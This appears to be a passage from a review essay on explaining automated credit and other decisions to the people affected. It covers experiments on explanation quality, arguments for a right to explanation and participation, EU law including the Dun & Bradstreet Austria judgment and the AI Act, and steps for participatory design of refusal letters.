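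In a later test without help, people who had seen real reasons were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had seen none. Real reasons clearly led to smaller errors than empty ones, though their advantage over no explanation was less certain. Yet people were about equally satisfied with the computer assistant whether its explanations were real or empty. Those who got empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who got none, so adding an explanation doesn't necessarily please people.

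Earlier experiments also had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes one by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations raised trust in a recommendation system as much as real ones did. In another, by Liu, they raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. This could matter for AI-assisted decisions because a judge or loan officer often signs the letter announcing the decision. *The Drawback of Insight* (Pias, Freel and colleagues, 2024) found that empty explanations increased agreement with an AI system, while detailed ones could reduce it.

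Poor explanations can also make people less likely to accept a system's decisions. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) tested a system that recognised activities in videos, and found that people given low-quality explanations agreed with it less than people given none, even when it was right. A bank that explains its loan refusals badly might therefore get more appeals, many of them from people it was right to refuse.

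### What someone needs to win

Suspecting an error is not enough to overturn a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that standard explanation methods, even combined with common sense, show only that a model goes wrong somewhere near a person's case. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have approved her with $100 more income, and object that two people $100 apart should get the same answer. If she is right, the bank has misjudged one of the two cases, but its mistake could be that it would approve the applicant with the higher income.

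Freiesleben and colleagues then describe evidence that should make a bank change its decision by its own standards. One kind is a wrong fact in the file, if correcting it would reverse the decision. Another is relevant information that the model never considered, as when a student accused of cheating produces earlier drafts of her essay. They also count disagreement among equally good models. If q is the share of those models that would approve an applicant, then:

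chance that a randomly chosen model misjudges her ≥ the smaller of q and 1 − q

A bank might have 100 equally good models to choose from, of which 30 would approve a loan applicant and 70 would refuse her. If her true record warrants approval, 70 models are wrong, and if it warrants refusal, 30 are wrong, so a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. That figure describes the bank's way of choosing a model. It is not the chance that her own refusal is wrong, because if refusal is correct, the model that refused her made no mistake. The disagreement is a good reason for someone to review her case, but a weaker reason to lend her the money.

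All of this evidence helps people hold the bank to its own standards. Someone who thinks it is unfair to count length of residence also needs to know why the bank counts it. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people need to understand a system's purpose as well as its workings to decide whether and how to contest a decision. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) similarly argues for explaining why an organisation developed and deployed the system.

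### How the measure of success affects the explanation

A deployer that judges explanations by trust or complaint numbers will probably choose different ones from a deployer that counts errors found. In the entrance-exam experiment, participants said that 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72.4% of those with arguments for and against. A company using these ratings would choose the explanations that led people to accept the most wrong answers. Those explanations were also not accounts of the AI's reasoning, because Palod and colleagues had used a different model to write them afterwards.

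Researchers sometimes use trust as a measure of success too. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* counts higher perceived trust as an improvement, and reports that it rose by about a quarter of a point when charts came with text from a language model. In that study, neither trust nor understanding depended on whether the AI was right. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of AI answers based on retrieved documents, found that people's trust did not always match the quality of the answers.

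Measuring how much people rely on a system is better than asking whether they trust it, but greater reliance is good only if the system is trustworthy. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) criticises trust questionnaires and measures reliance instead. In its experiment, counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance, but only when participants could see all the relevant features.

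In the bank's case, the soothing and informative letters would each lead to 300 appeals, so they would look equally good by that measure. The informative letter would force the bank to admit up to 75 mistakes instead of 30. That might embarrass the bank, but it would also let it make loans it should have made in the first place, so it has some reason to prefer the informative letter. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) are more pessimistic in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*. They argue that companies have incentives to make explanations useful to decision makers but not to decision subjects, and give the example of insurers that use opaque algorithms to deny necessary treatment.

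The success rate of appeals would be a poor measure on its own. If the bank wrongly refused 100 people, and its letter discouraged everyone from appealing except ten of them with obvious errors in their files, every appeal might succeed while 90 errors went unchallenged. The bank would also need to know how many wrong refusals it had made in total.

### The comparison that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be appeal rates for correct and incorrect decisions, reported separately for each kind of explanation and each group of people. One summary measure for a group would be:

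selectivity = appeal rate among the wrongly refused − appeal rate among the rightly refused

Selectivity is zero for the soothing letter (30% − 30%) and 50 points for the informative one (75% − 25%). It needs to be read alongside the appeal rate among people who were wrongly refused, because a letter could also raise selectivity just by discouraging unjustified appeals.

A good average could again hide a difference between groups. If half of the 100 wrongly refused applicants owned their homes and half rented, the informative letter's 75 appeals might come from 45 owners (90%) and 30 renters (60%). Mansi and colleagues cite research suggesting that fear, feelings of obligation or mistrust of human institutions can lead people to accept AI decisions too readily, and that culture and economic insecurity contribute. An explanation that helps confident, well-off applicants challenge a decision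 may therefore help others much less.

The easiest test would be to repeat the Dublin study, but tell participants the facts of their imagined case and make the ruling correct for half of them and incorrect for the rest. Researchers could also add an empty explanation to find out whether content matters, and recruit people who had been through the courts.

A test with real decisions would be harder, because nobody knows in advance which refusals are wrong. A bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, and appeals reveal only the errors that someone challenges. The bank would have to assign letters at random and let independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The reviewers would look for wrong records, neglected evidence and departures from the bank's own rules, without knowing which letter each applicant had received.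 Researchers would also need to follow the appeals to the end, since a bank might reject a justified one.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrongly refused applicants who appeal, researchers would need about 390 such applicants for each letter. If one refusal in ten were wrong, they would have to review about 3,900 refusals per letter, and the same number again for each group they wanted to study separately. A small lender would have to pool its cases with other lenders to reach those numbers.

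## Are affected people owed a say in how decisions about them are explained?

A large enough trial could show the bank which letter best helps wrongly refused applicants appeal. The bank could then adopt that letter without asking applicants what it should contain. Applicants might still have grounds for complaint, depending on what the bank owes them, which a trial cannot determine.

Supporters of participation often claim both that it produces better explanations and that affected people have a right to it. Suppose a panel of a bank's past applicants writes a letter explaining refusals, and it leads 60 of 100 wrongly refused people to appeal. A psychologist working alone writes one that leads 75 to appeal. If participation matters only for its results, the bank should use the psychologist's letter. If applicants have a right to a say, the bank wrongs them by overruling the panel, even though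 its choice helps 15 more people. But those 15 have a claim too, and perhaps none of them sat on the panel. A right to a say is therefore more plausible if it comes with a minimum that no panel can remove, such as each applicant's right to see her own payment record.

### Acting for yourself within an institution

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

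1. People spend much of their lives dealing with institutions, such as banks and employers, whose rules other people write.
2. To protect their interests there, they need to be able to speak and act for themselves on the basis of good information. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy.
3. They need it before a decision, so that they can plan around the rules, and afterwards, so that they can point out mistakes and hold someone responsible.
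4. They can do neither if nobody tells them what the rules are and why the institution has them.
5. This interest is important enough to give institutions a duty to explain.

The argument supports a fuller explanation than most refused applicants get. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes four functions of an explanation, and a letter may perform one without the others. A factual explanation would tell our applicant that she lost three points for her late payment. A normative one would tell her why the bank thinks it fair to count length of residence. An actionable one would tell her how to get a wrong record corrected, and an institutional one would name the person who approved the decision and their supervisor. Telling her that she needs to earn $15,000 more helps her plan, but she needs the other information to hold anyone responsible.

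Vredenburgh's argument gives less support to a role in design. Our applicant could argue her case with an explanation she had no part in writing, as long as it contained what she needed. She would have a complaint if it didn't, so the argument does seem to support a right to object to the letter and ask for a better explanation. That right is much weaker than a right to help decide what every applicant receives.

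### Power over a whole community

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, calls Vredenburgh's case for an individual right excellent but asks instead what powerful organisations owe the political community. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. AI lets fewer people exercise more of this power. For example, the head of the company that makes COMPAS, a program used in US courts, could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness.

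Lazar accepts that such power can protect the weak, but holds that even then it is in tension with individual liberty, people's standing as moral equals and a community's ability to govern itself. It is therefore acceptable only when people with the proper authority exercise it through legitimate procedures. When the powerful use it to govern, reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to work out that these conditions hold. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement, and argues that the powerful can meet it only by explaining their decisions.

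This argument makes the public, rather than the individual applicant, the audience for an explanation. The bank could send a million applicants accurate advice about their incomes and still leave the public unable to judge whether its lending rule is legitimate. It could better help the public judge this by publishing the rule, the gap between owners and renters, and the name of the committee that approved both, even if it sent no personal letters. A reassuring letter would not be enough either, because Lazar requires a justified understanding, not merely a feeling of understanding.

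Whether a bank governs anyone is debatable. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions, and his main examples are government agencies and social media companies. A small lender with many competitors has power over our applicant, but she can go elsewhere. A firm whose scores most lenders use is much closer to governing. Lazar also points out that small effects on individuals can add up to a great deal of power when one organisation causes all of them.

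Lazar's premises about proper authority and collective self-government don't require each bank to have a panel of applicants help design its explanations, because a community can govern itself through a legislature that tells banks what to disclose. His account of understanding gives a more modest reason to involve affected people. An explanation has to suit its audience's goals and abilities, which the bank may not know. But the bank could learn about them by consulting applicants, without letting them make any of the decisions.

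### Being wronged as someone who knows things

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is about wrongs that people suffer as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts they need to make sense of what is happening to them. Fricker's best-known example of this is sexual harassment before people had a name for it. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) applies Fricker's ideas, and later additions to them, to automated systems.

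Quaresmini and colleagues treat each wrong as a shortfall:

deficit = |ideal condition − actual condition|

In accounts of testimonial injustice, a speaker's credibility should ideally match her reliability. Suppose that renters who dispute a payment record are right 80% of the time, but bank staff believe them only 50% of the time, a deficit of 30 points. If owners are equally reliable and staff believe them 75% of the time, their deficit is five points. Quaresmini and colleagues count such deficits as injustice only if they are systematic and structured by prejudice about identity, so the bank would still have to find out why its staff doubt renters. They also acknowledge that the formula does not capture everything wrong with treating people this way.

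The bank could reduce the renters' deficit by training its staff to check disputed records properly, without asking renters to design anything. A lack of concepts is harder to fix from inside the bank. Some seasonal workers may clearly understand why they move so often, but the bank's form reduces this to "years at address: 1". Quaresmini and colleagues describe a form of injustice in which people have the concepts they need, but powerful listeners dismiss those concepts or force them into a dominant framework. They trace this idea to the philosopher Kristie Dotson.

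The strongest support for giving affected people a role in designing explanations comes from what Fricker calls hermeneutical marginalisation, the exclusion of a social group from the practices through which a society forms its shared concepts. Because the problem is the group's lack of participation, even a perfect letter explaining a decision would not reduce it if outsiders wrote the letter.

This argument applies much more strongly to some affected people than to others. An applicant refused a mortgage on a second home is affected by the decision, but probably belongs to a group that already has plenty of influence over how people talk about credit. One bank's letters also contribute only a little to the concepts a society shares. So the argument gives marginalised groups a claim to priority, but it doesn't entitle every applicant to a place on the panel.

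Some ways of involving people are also wrong on this view. A bank that collects renters' stories and then makes all the decisions without them may be treating them as mere sources of information, which Quaresmini and colleagues call epistemic objectification. If the bank repeatedly asks them to educate its executives about poverty without paying them, this may be epistemic exploitation, in which disadvantaged people do an unfair share of the work of explaining their disadvantage.

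### The principle that everyone affected should have a say

Many democratic theorists hold that people whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This all-affected principle calls for participation rather than information. How a bank chooses to explain its decisions affects what applicants do next, so on this principle applicants should help make that choice.

It is hard to decide who counts as affected. The bank's explanations also affect existing borrowers, who may pay more if applicants learn to manipulate the score, and people who never applied because they expected a refusal. Defenders of giving affected people a say can reply that each person's influence should be proportional to their stake, which would give refused applicants more weight than depositors. But someone has to measure those stakes, and the bank is a poor choice to do it.

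People also don't usually think that businesses owe a vote to everyone they affect. A café's regulars lose something when it closes, but the owner doesn't have to let them vote on it. The principle is more convincing when people depend on something they can't easily get elsewhere, such as credit when every lender uses the same score. In such cases, it relies on much the same concern about power as Lazar's argument.

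The lending rule affects our applicant far more than the letter does, so it would be odd to give her a say in how the bank explains the points for length of residence but not in whether it should count length of residence at all. To be consistent, anyone who defends the principle for explanations would have to extend it to the rule or explain why participation should stop at the wording.

### Noticing what others miss

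Suresh and colleagues appealed to standpoint theory, the view that what people can easily find out depends on their social position. On this view, disadvantaged people are sometimes better placed to see how an institution works, because they have to deal with rules that others can ignore. For example, a manager who has owned a house for 20 years has never had to think about what the residence rule does to someone whose lease has ended.

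This argument for participation depends on its results. If tenants notice that following the advice to "earn $10,000 more" would make some of them lose their subsidised homes, the bank has a good reason to consult tenants. That reason would be weaker if the bank could learn the same thing from a housing charity. Standpoint theory can therefore support participation without showing that anyone has a right to it, and a project in which affected people found nothing new would weaken the theory's case for participation in that setting.

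Standpoint theorists usually add that people have to develop this advantage by comparing their experiences and working out what they have in common. This matters for design because an applicant who meets the bank's staff for an hour, and never meets another refused applicant, may know no more than the staff about how the rule treats renters. The theory also gives little guidance when disadvantaged people disagree. For example, a poor pensioner who has lived in one house for 40 years might reasonably like the residence rule.

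### Would someone else do it better?

A regulator can demand the model and thousands of applicants' records, so it could find mismatches between the explanations and the model that applicants can't see. Consumer organisations have lawyers and experience from earlier cases. If only results matter, applicants may do best to leave the design of explanations to regulators and consumer organisations.

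Regulators often start from individual complaints, and people complain when a decision looks wrong to them. Advocates also want individuals to get their own explanations. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, describes the right as essential for accountability and redress. If people are owed a say by right, whether a representative can provide it depends largely on who chooses the representative. Tenants have a say through a tenants' union because they can elect and dismiss its officers, but they can't dismiss a financial regulator, even one that protects them well.

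Another objection is that few people want to take part. A loan applicant is unlikely to want to spend time discussing comparison groups. This does little to weaken the claim that affected people have a right to a say, since people keep their right to vote even when most others don't use it. It does more to weaken the claim that participation leads to better results, because the few who volunteer may be unlike the rest. The bank could reduce this problem by choosing people by lot and paying them, much as courts do with jurors.

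Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also draw on juries when they object that explanations to the people affected may not do what the law needs. They say that lawyers use "reason-giving" to cover both explanation and justification. An explanation picks out the main factors behind a decision. A justification adds why the decision was right, usually by stating a rule broader than the case, which then guides other people and binds the decision maker. A SHAP chart binds nobody, so if it shows our applicant that a late payment took three points off her score, the bank can still take off five for the next applicant.

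They note that jurors don't legally have to give reasons, because deliberating with one another already restrains their judgement. They conclude that policymakers should reconsider a right to explanation, which in some cases could do people more harm than good. But the jury comparison also suggests a use for participation. A group of applicants and staff who had to agree on the lending rule might restrain the bank, even if a chart can't.

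The bank may also fear that applicants who help to write its explanations will learn to game the score, for example by inventing an address history rather than by earning more, which the bank would welcome. That risk depends on what the bank discloses, whoever designs the disclosure. A panel could insist that every letter show the payment record and name the comparison group without learning how many points an applicant loses for a late payment. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* proposes different levels of access, so that protecting security, personal data and trade secrets need not prevent all explanation. Under such a scheme, an auditor might see the weights when the panel could not. If the bank then told the panel that a request was impossible, the panel would have to trust the auditor to check.

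### What European law grants

The rules differ in what they cover and how far they have taken effect. In each, "form" means the choice of what to explain and how to present it.

| Rule | What a person can get | When it applies | Who decides the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision | Already applies | The organisation, subject to regulators and courts |
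| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing | National rules due to apply from 20 November 2026 | The lender |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Disputable: August 2026 or December 2027 | The deployer |
| Platform Work Directive | An explanation of automated decisions about platform work | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | The platform, which must consult workers' representatives about its systems |

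The leading case on the GDPR is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused CK, as the court papers call her, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how the firm had scored her, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the firm had assessed her as unable to afford the contract.

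CK's attempt to get a proper answer shows how little one person can do alone. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain, and a federal court found in October 2019 that it had failed to do so. Vienna's city council then refused to enforce the decision, saying the firm had already done enough, although the firm had told her nothing more. She went back to court. Most people would not find years of litigation worthwhile over a contract this small, but a firm that specialises in credit assessments may affect many of them, which is the situation Lazar worries about.

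A Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the firm would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. That would have revealed information about other people, and the firm was already claiming its method as a trade secret.

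The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and the result it produced. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, and the complexity of the system is no excuse. Our bank might satisfy the Court by printing its formula, which has only three terms, but a bank that used a neural network could not do the same.

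The Court suggested that a national court might accept information about how far changes in a person's data would have changed the result. That sounds like a counterfactual explanation, so a bank might tell our applicant only about the $15,000. But the Court also held that the right exists mainly to let people express their views and contest decisions. If our applicant disputed the late payment, a letter that mentioned only income would do little to help her contest the decision, and she would have a good argument that it was inadequate. She could also ask for the record itself, because a separate part of Article 15 gives people access to their data so that they can check it.

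The Court held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. But CK was not automatically entitled to see everything. An organisation that claims protection for trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much to disclose. This procedure is a good answer to the claim that secrecy makes explanation impossible, but it also means that an official, rather than CK, may be the only person outside the firm who can check whether the explanation is true.

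### Legal reasons and technical ones

Article 15(1)(h) is mainly about decisions made "solely" by automated means. According to Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, the Court had already read this broadly in 2023, when it held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Consumer Credit Directive requires only that the assessment involve automated processing. The lender must then give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the processing's logic, risks and effect on the decision. The consumer can also state her point of view and ask for a review.

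Górski thinks the directive is still vague about what the explanation should contain. A lender might claim to comply by saying that it used AI, listing the data, describing the model's general behaviour or printing formulas. National courts have often accepted general explanations under the GDPR. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court required only the overall weights, not the reasons for an individual result, although the overall weights could mislead someone whose case depended on an unusual factor. The 2025 judgment makes that position harder to defend, because the Court said organisations also have to explain the result.

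Górski mainly argues that technical explanations can't fulfil the right on their own. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. People expect a judge to state the facts and the relevant law and connect them with an argument, not to describe which neurons fired or how her mind wandered during the hearing. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness can't justify a ruling simply by saying that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision simply by citing a credit score. The bank should say which data it used, why they are relevant and how they fit into the decision.

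This would help our applicant. She would learn why the bank counts length of residence, which she can't learn from an attribution, and could challenge the reason. But she can safely rely on a justification only if it matches what the model did. CK received a reasonable-sounding explanation based on equal weighting, along with a score that contradicted the real one. The words "actually applied" in the judgment guard against this, but enforcing them takes technical evidence. So lenders probably owe people a justification in ordinary language and regulators enough access to test whether it is true.

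Other research also finds a gap between what the law requires and what explanation methods provide. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), by Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and others, examines what several areas of European law require of explanations, from data protection to product liability. It concludes that each area requires different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them, particularly fidelity. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed explanations to legal experts and practitioners, who found them hard to understand and lacking in information. A refused applicant is unlikely to understand such explanations better than these lawyers did without help.

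*An Uninterpretable Right* goes further and argues that rights to explanation are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are too different. This is a serious worry about large neural networks, but it is less persuasive for models that people can read, such as the lending formula, where the bank's staff chose each factor and can be asked why. An engineer can also evaluate explanation methods without meeting an affected person. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scores methods against the Act's requirements using properties such as faithfulness and robustness, and the methods strongest in those two repeatedly rank near the top. Such a ranking can help a bank avoid false explanations, but it can't help the bank decide which true explanation to give.

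### The AI Act's uncertain start

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, even when a human makes the final decision. The decision must have a significant effect on the person, who must also believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person's own view of the harm therefore helps determine whether they qualify for an explanation, but it gives them no influence over what the deployer writes.

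Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. Arguably, though, "to the extent" lets Article 86 fill gaps in the directive. The two duties overlap so much that this may make little difference to our credit applicant. Article 86 matters more to a job applicant whom a high-risk system helped to reject. She has no equivalent of the credit directive, and the GDPR rule may not cover her if a recruiter made the final choice.

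The date from which she could use Article 86 is unclear. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, did not change Article 86. But it postponed the section containing the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and for uses such as recruitment those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a deployer could argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk and so Article 86 does not apply.

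The amended act also exempts the operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before that date, unless the systems' designs change significantly afterwards. An employer that installs recruitment software in 2027 might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86, as long as the software's design doesn't change significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must make systems intended for the authorities' use comply with the act by 2 August 2030.

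People outside the EU may have less legal basis for demanding an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the European rules with India's. India's data protection act provides for a summary of a person's data and of what an organisation does with them, and its freedom of information law, which covers the state, refers to decision-making processes. But the paper concludes that people in India have no right to an explanation of an automated decision. An Indian loan applicant could find out that a bank held her address history, but might not find out that this was why the bank rejected her.

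### Workers have representatives, but applicants do not

Only the Platform Work Directive gives affected people a role before the decisions are made. It covers companies such as food-delivery and ride-hailing platforms, which use software to assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts. A platform must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems or change them substantially. A courier can also ask for an explanation of an automated decision about her, and the platform must give written reasons if it suspends her account or refuses to pay her.

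The representatives can choose an expert to help them when they need one to examine the proposal. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's reasonable costs. This arrangement combines much of what regulators and affected people can each offer. Couriers know that a restaurant always runs late on Fridays and that the software counts the delay against them, and the expert can check the data to see whether this happens across the city.

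The directive does not require participatory design. Platforms don't have to consult representatives separately about explanations, though representatives could raise them when discussing a new system. The platform must exchange views with them but does not need their agreement. The duty to consult also covers only people in an employment relationship, so self-employed couriers can get an explanation of a decision but do not have the same collective role. The deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether consultation changes what platforms tell people.

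Lawmakers could not simply copy this arrangement for loans. Couriers who work for the same platform can meet, compare their experiences and elect someone to speak for them. Refused loan applicants don't know who the others are, and most have no continuing relationship with the bank. Before requiring a bank to consult them, lawmakers would have to decide whether a consumer organisation, a tenants' union or a paid panel chosen by lot should speak for them, and whether the bank could ignore what these representatives said.

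## What does participatory design of explanations involve, step by step?

A bank could set up a panel of refused applicants before any law requires one. Many of the methods available for running such a panel come from participatory design, which began in workplaces where unions already represented workers.

### Scandinavian origins

In the 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions wanted their members to influence how employers used computers. The first project grew out of a resolution at the 1970 annual meeting of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union and ran from 1971 to 1973. A history from Bauhaus Dessau, a German design institution, lists later projects in Sweden (1975–79) and Denmark (1977–80). Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, traces this work to a commitment to industrial democracy, the idea that workers should share control of their workplaces.

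UTOPIA, a project that began in 1980, brought software designers together with graphics workers. According to *Bringing Design to Software*, the workers acted out scenarios with crude mock-ups to see what their jobs might be like with new technology. The project produced a working system, which several newspapers tested.

### How much power participants hold

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) graded participation by how much power citizens gain, using an eight-rung ladder that she called a simplification. The lowest two rungs are manipulation and therapy. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people may hear about plans, comment on them or advise, but the authorities keep the right to decide. The top three are partnership (citizens can negotiate), delegated power (they hold most of the decision-making seats) and citizen control (they run the programme).

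Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, drew on nine traditions of participation to describe four modes. Here is how each might look at the bank:

| Mode | What refused applicants would do |
|---|---|
| Consult | Rank two draft letters |
| Include | Discuss the merits of a fixed set of drafts |
| Collaborate | Write drafts with staff, from which the bank chooses |
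| Own | Decide how the project runs and which letter the bank sends |

A project can give people more power in some respects than in others. For example, the bank might let applicants write letters from scratch but still choose which applicants take part. Delgado and colleagues therefore also ask why people are taking part, what they can influence, who is involved and what form participation takes. They don't claim that every project should aim for ownership.

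### Two untested procedures

Dhar and colleagues organise the design of an explanation around three questions: who needs it, what it should explain and how to deliver it. The "what" covers whether to explain one decision or the whole model, whether to look at the model's behaviour or its internal workings, how much access the method needs and what resources it takes to run. The "how" is a choice between numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools. A designer could answer these questions alone, so the procedure is participatory only if affected people help to answer them. Dhar and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a thought experiment about a hospital and leave testing to future work.

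In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose that citizens share authority in all five phases of an AI project: framing the problem, design, building, deployment and maintenance. They developed this lifecycle in four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. No lay citizens took part, although the lifecycle is meant to include them. Mushkani and colleagues call the lifecycle conceptual and have not measured its costs or shown that it reduces harm.

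Together with research on recruitment, these proposals suggest nine steps. Real projects have included some of them, but no one seems to have tested the whole sequence at a lender.

### 1. State which choices are open

The bank presents its model, its legal duties and its reasons for wanting new letters. By the end of this step, it should have a written list of which choices participants can make, which they can only advise on, and which are closed to them, with a reason for each closed choice.

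The first choice on the list should be whether to use the model at all, so this step has to come before the bank buys or builds it. None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed gave participants that option. Mushkani and colleagues also ask how citizens' views will reshape the original problem statement. The bank might start with "our letters cause too many complaints", and refused applicants might change this to "the bank's records are wrong and nobody corrects them". The second problem calls for a different letter and better record-keeping.

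The law limits what participants can choose to leave out of an explanation. US lenders can't omit a principal reason for refusing credit, so if late payments were one, a panel could not vote to leave them out because people find them embarrassing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that this duty still applies after recent changes to US credit rules. In 2025 the consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on explaining decisions by complex algorithms, but the underlying requirements stayed in force.

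This step goes wrong when the bank closes a decision to participants because their input would be inconvenient. For example, it might invite comments on the wording of the letter but refuse to discuss the residence rule because it is "company policy". If the bank has to give a reason for every decision it closes, participants can at least see when it doesn't have one.

### 2. Identify the people affected

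If the bank looks for participants in its own database, it will find people it refused and people who got a loan on worse terms than they wanted. It will miss those who never applied because they expected a refusal, and relatives who depend on a loan in someone else's name. These people never use the system, but the bank's rule affects them too. A tenants' group or a debt adviser may know how to reach them.

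Dhar and colleagues provide a useful checklist of four roles, but they warn that a single role can hide important differences. A senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor are both clinicians but may have very different amounts of time to read an explanation. Among the bank's decision subjects, seasonal workers and long-settled pensioners may want opposite things from the residence rule. The bank should list groups whose circumstances differ in ways that matter to the score, and say why it has left any group out.

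The most likely mistake is to choose the people who are easiest to recruit. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 AI projects and found that they mostly recruited people who would use a system's outputs or who supplied or labelled its data. At the bank, those users would be loan officers.

### 3. Recruit, pay and inform them

Most of the projects in that review recruited through organisations. Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers, who relied heavily on personal contacts because cold calls often failed. One described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits and secured no collaborations. But another warned that people who rely too much on their own networks keep hearing from "the same people with the same interests".

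Unlike these researchers, the bank knows whom it has refused and can invite a random sample of them. But an invitation from a lender that has just turned someone down may look like marketing or a second chance at the loan. The tenants' group could send the invitations instead, if the bank paid it for the work. Either way, the invitation should say that taking part will not affect any application.

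Participants in Mushkani and colleagues' workshops thought that regular meetings would be feasible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Paying twelve people $30 an hour for six three-hour meetings would cost the bank another $6,480. The bank should state the pay in the invitation, because someone who has to give up a shift to join a panel needs to know it beforehand. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, paid people €12 for interviews about AI systems but told them only afterwards, so that nobody would come just for the money. That may be reasonable for a single interview.

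Participants then need enough information to argue with the bank's staff. For the lending formula, an hour with some invented applications might teach them how each fact changes a score. A neural network would take longer to understand, and participants might need an adviser the bank did not choose.

This step should produce a panel and, as Kim and colleagues recommend, a record of who declined or never replied. If 60% of the people invited rent their homes but only 25% of those who accept do, the bank can see that it needs to try again to recruit renters. This advice on recruitment comes from researchers' experience. Kim and colleagues did not compare recruitment methods or interview the community groups that researchers had approached.

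### 4. Collect questions before showing any method

The bank would learn more by describing a refusal to applicants and asking what they want to know than by first showing them a SHAP chart, because they would probably comment on the chart instead.

Schmude and colleagues provide a model for this. Their 24 participants had little or no experience of AI. Some were job-seekers or retired people, and others were professionals such as employment counsellors and care workers. Each received a description of either an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work or a health-monitoring wristband. They had 15 minutes to ask anything, then another 15 with a list of questions that AI developers and designers had put together.

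People asked unprompted about the features in the employment model, and about errors and limitations. They asked about training data mostly after seeing the list. They also asked questions the list did not cover, such as why anyone wanted the system, who was responsible for it and how to get a mistake corrected. Schmude and colleagues added these questions to a new "XAI Novice Question Bank".

Everyone saw the list second, so the earlier conversation may have prompted some of the later questions. Participants were also deciding whether an institution should adopt a system, which is different from asking why it turned them down. The order still makes sense for the bank, because a panel can look at a list later but can't forget it once they have seen it. The list is still useful, since several participants felt they were missing something but could not say what.

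At the end of this step the bank should have the questions in people's own words, along with who asked them. It then has to turn them into requirements. Four people might ask for quite different things:

| Who asks | Question | Content | Timing | Language and form | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | "Which late payment do you mean?" | Date, amount and creditor for every late payment counted | With the refusal | A letter in the language she applied in, which a screen reader can read | A named employee who can correct the record and rescore her |
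| Loan officer | "What do I say when she phones?" | The same record, and her score with and without it | Before the letter goes out | One screen, in the same words as the letter | A button that sends a disputed record for review |
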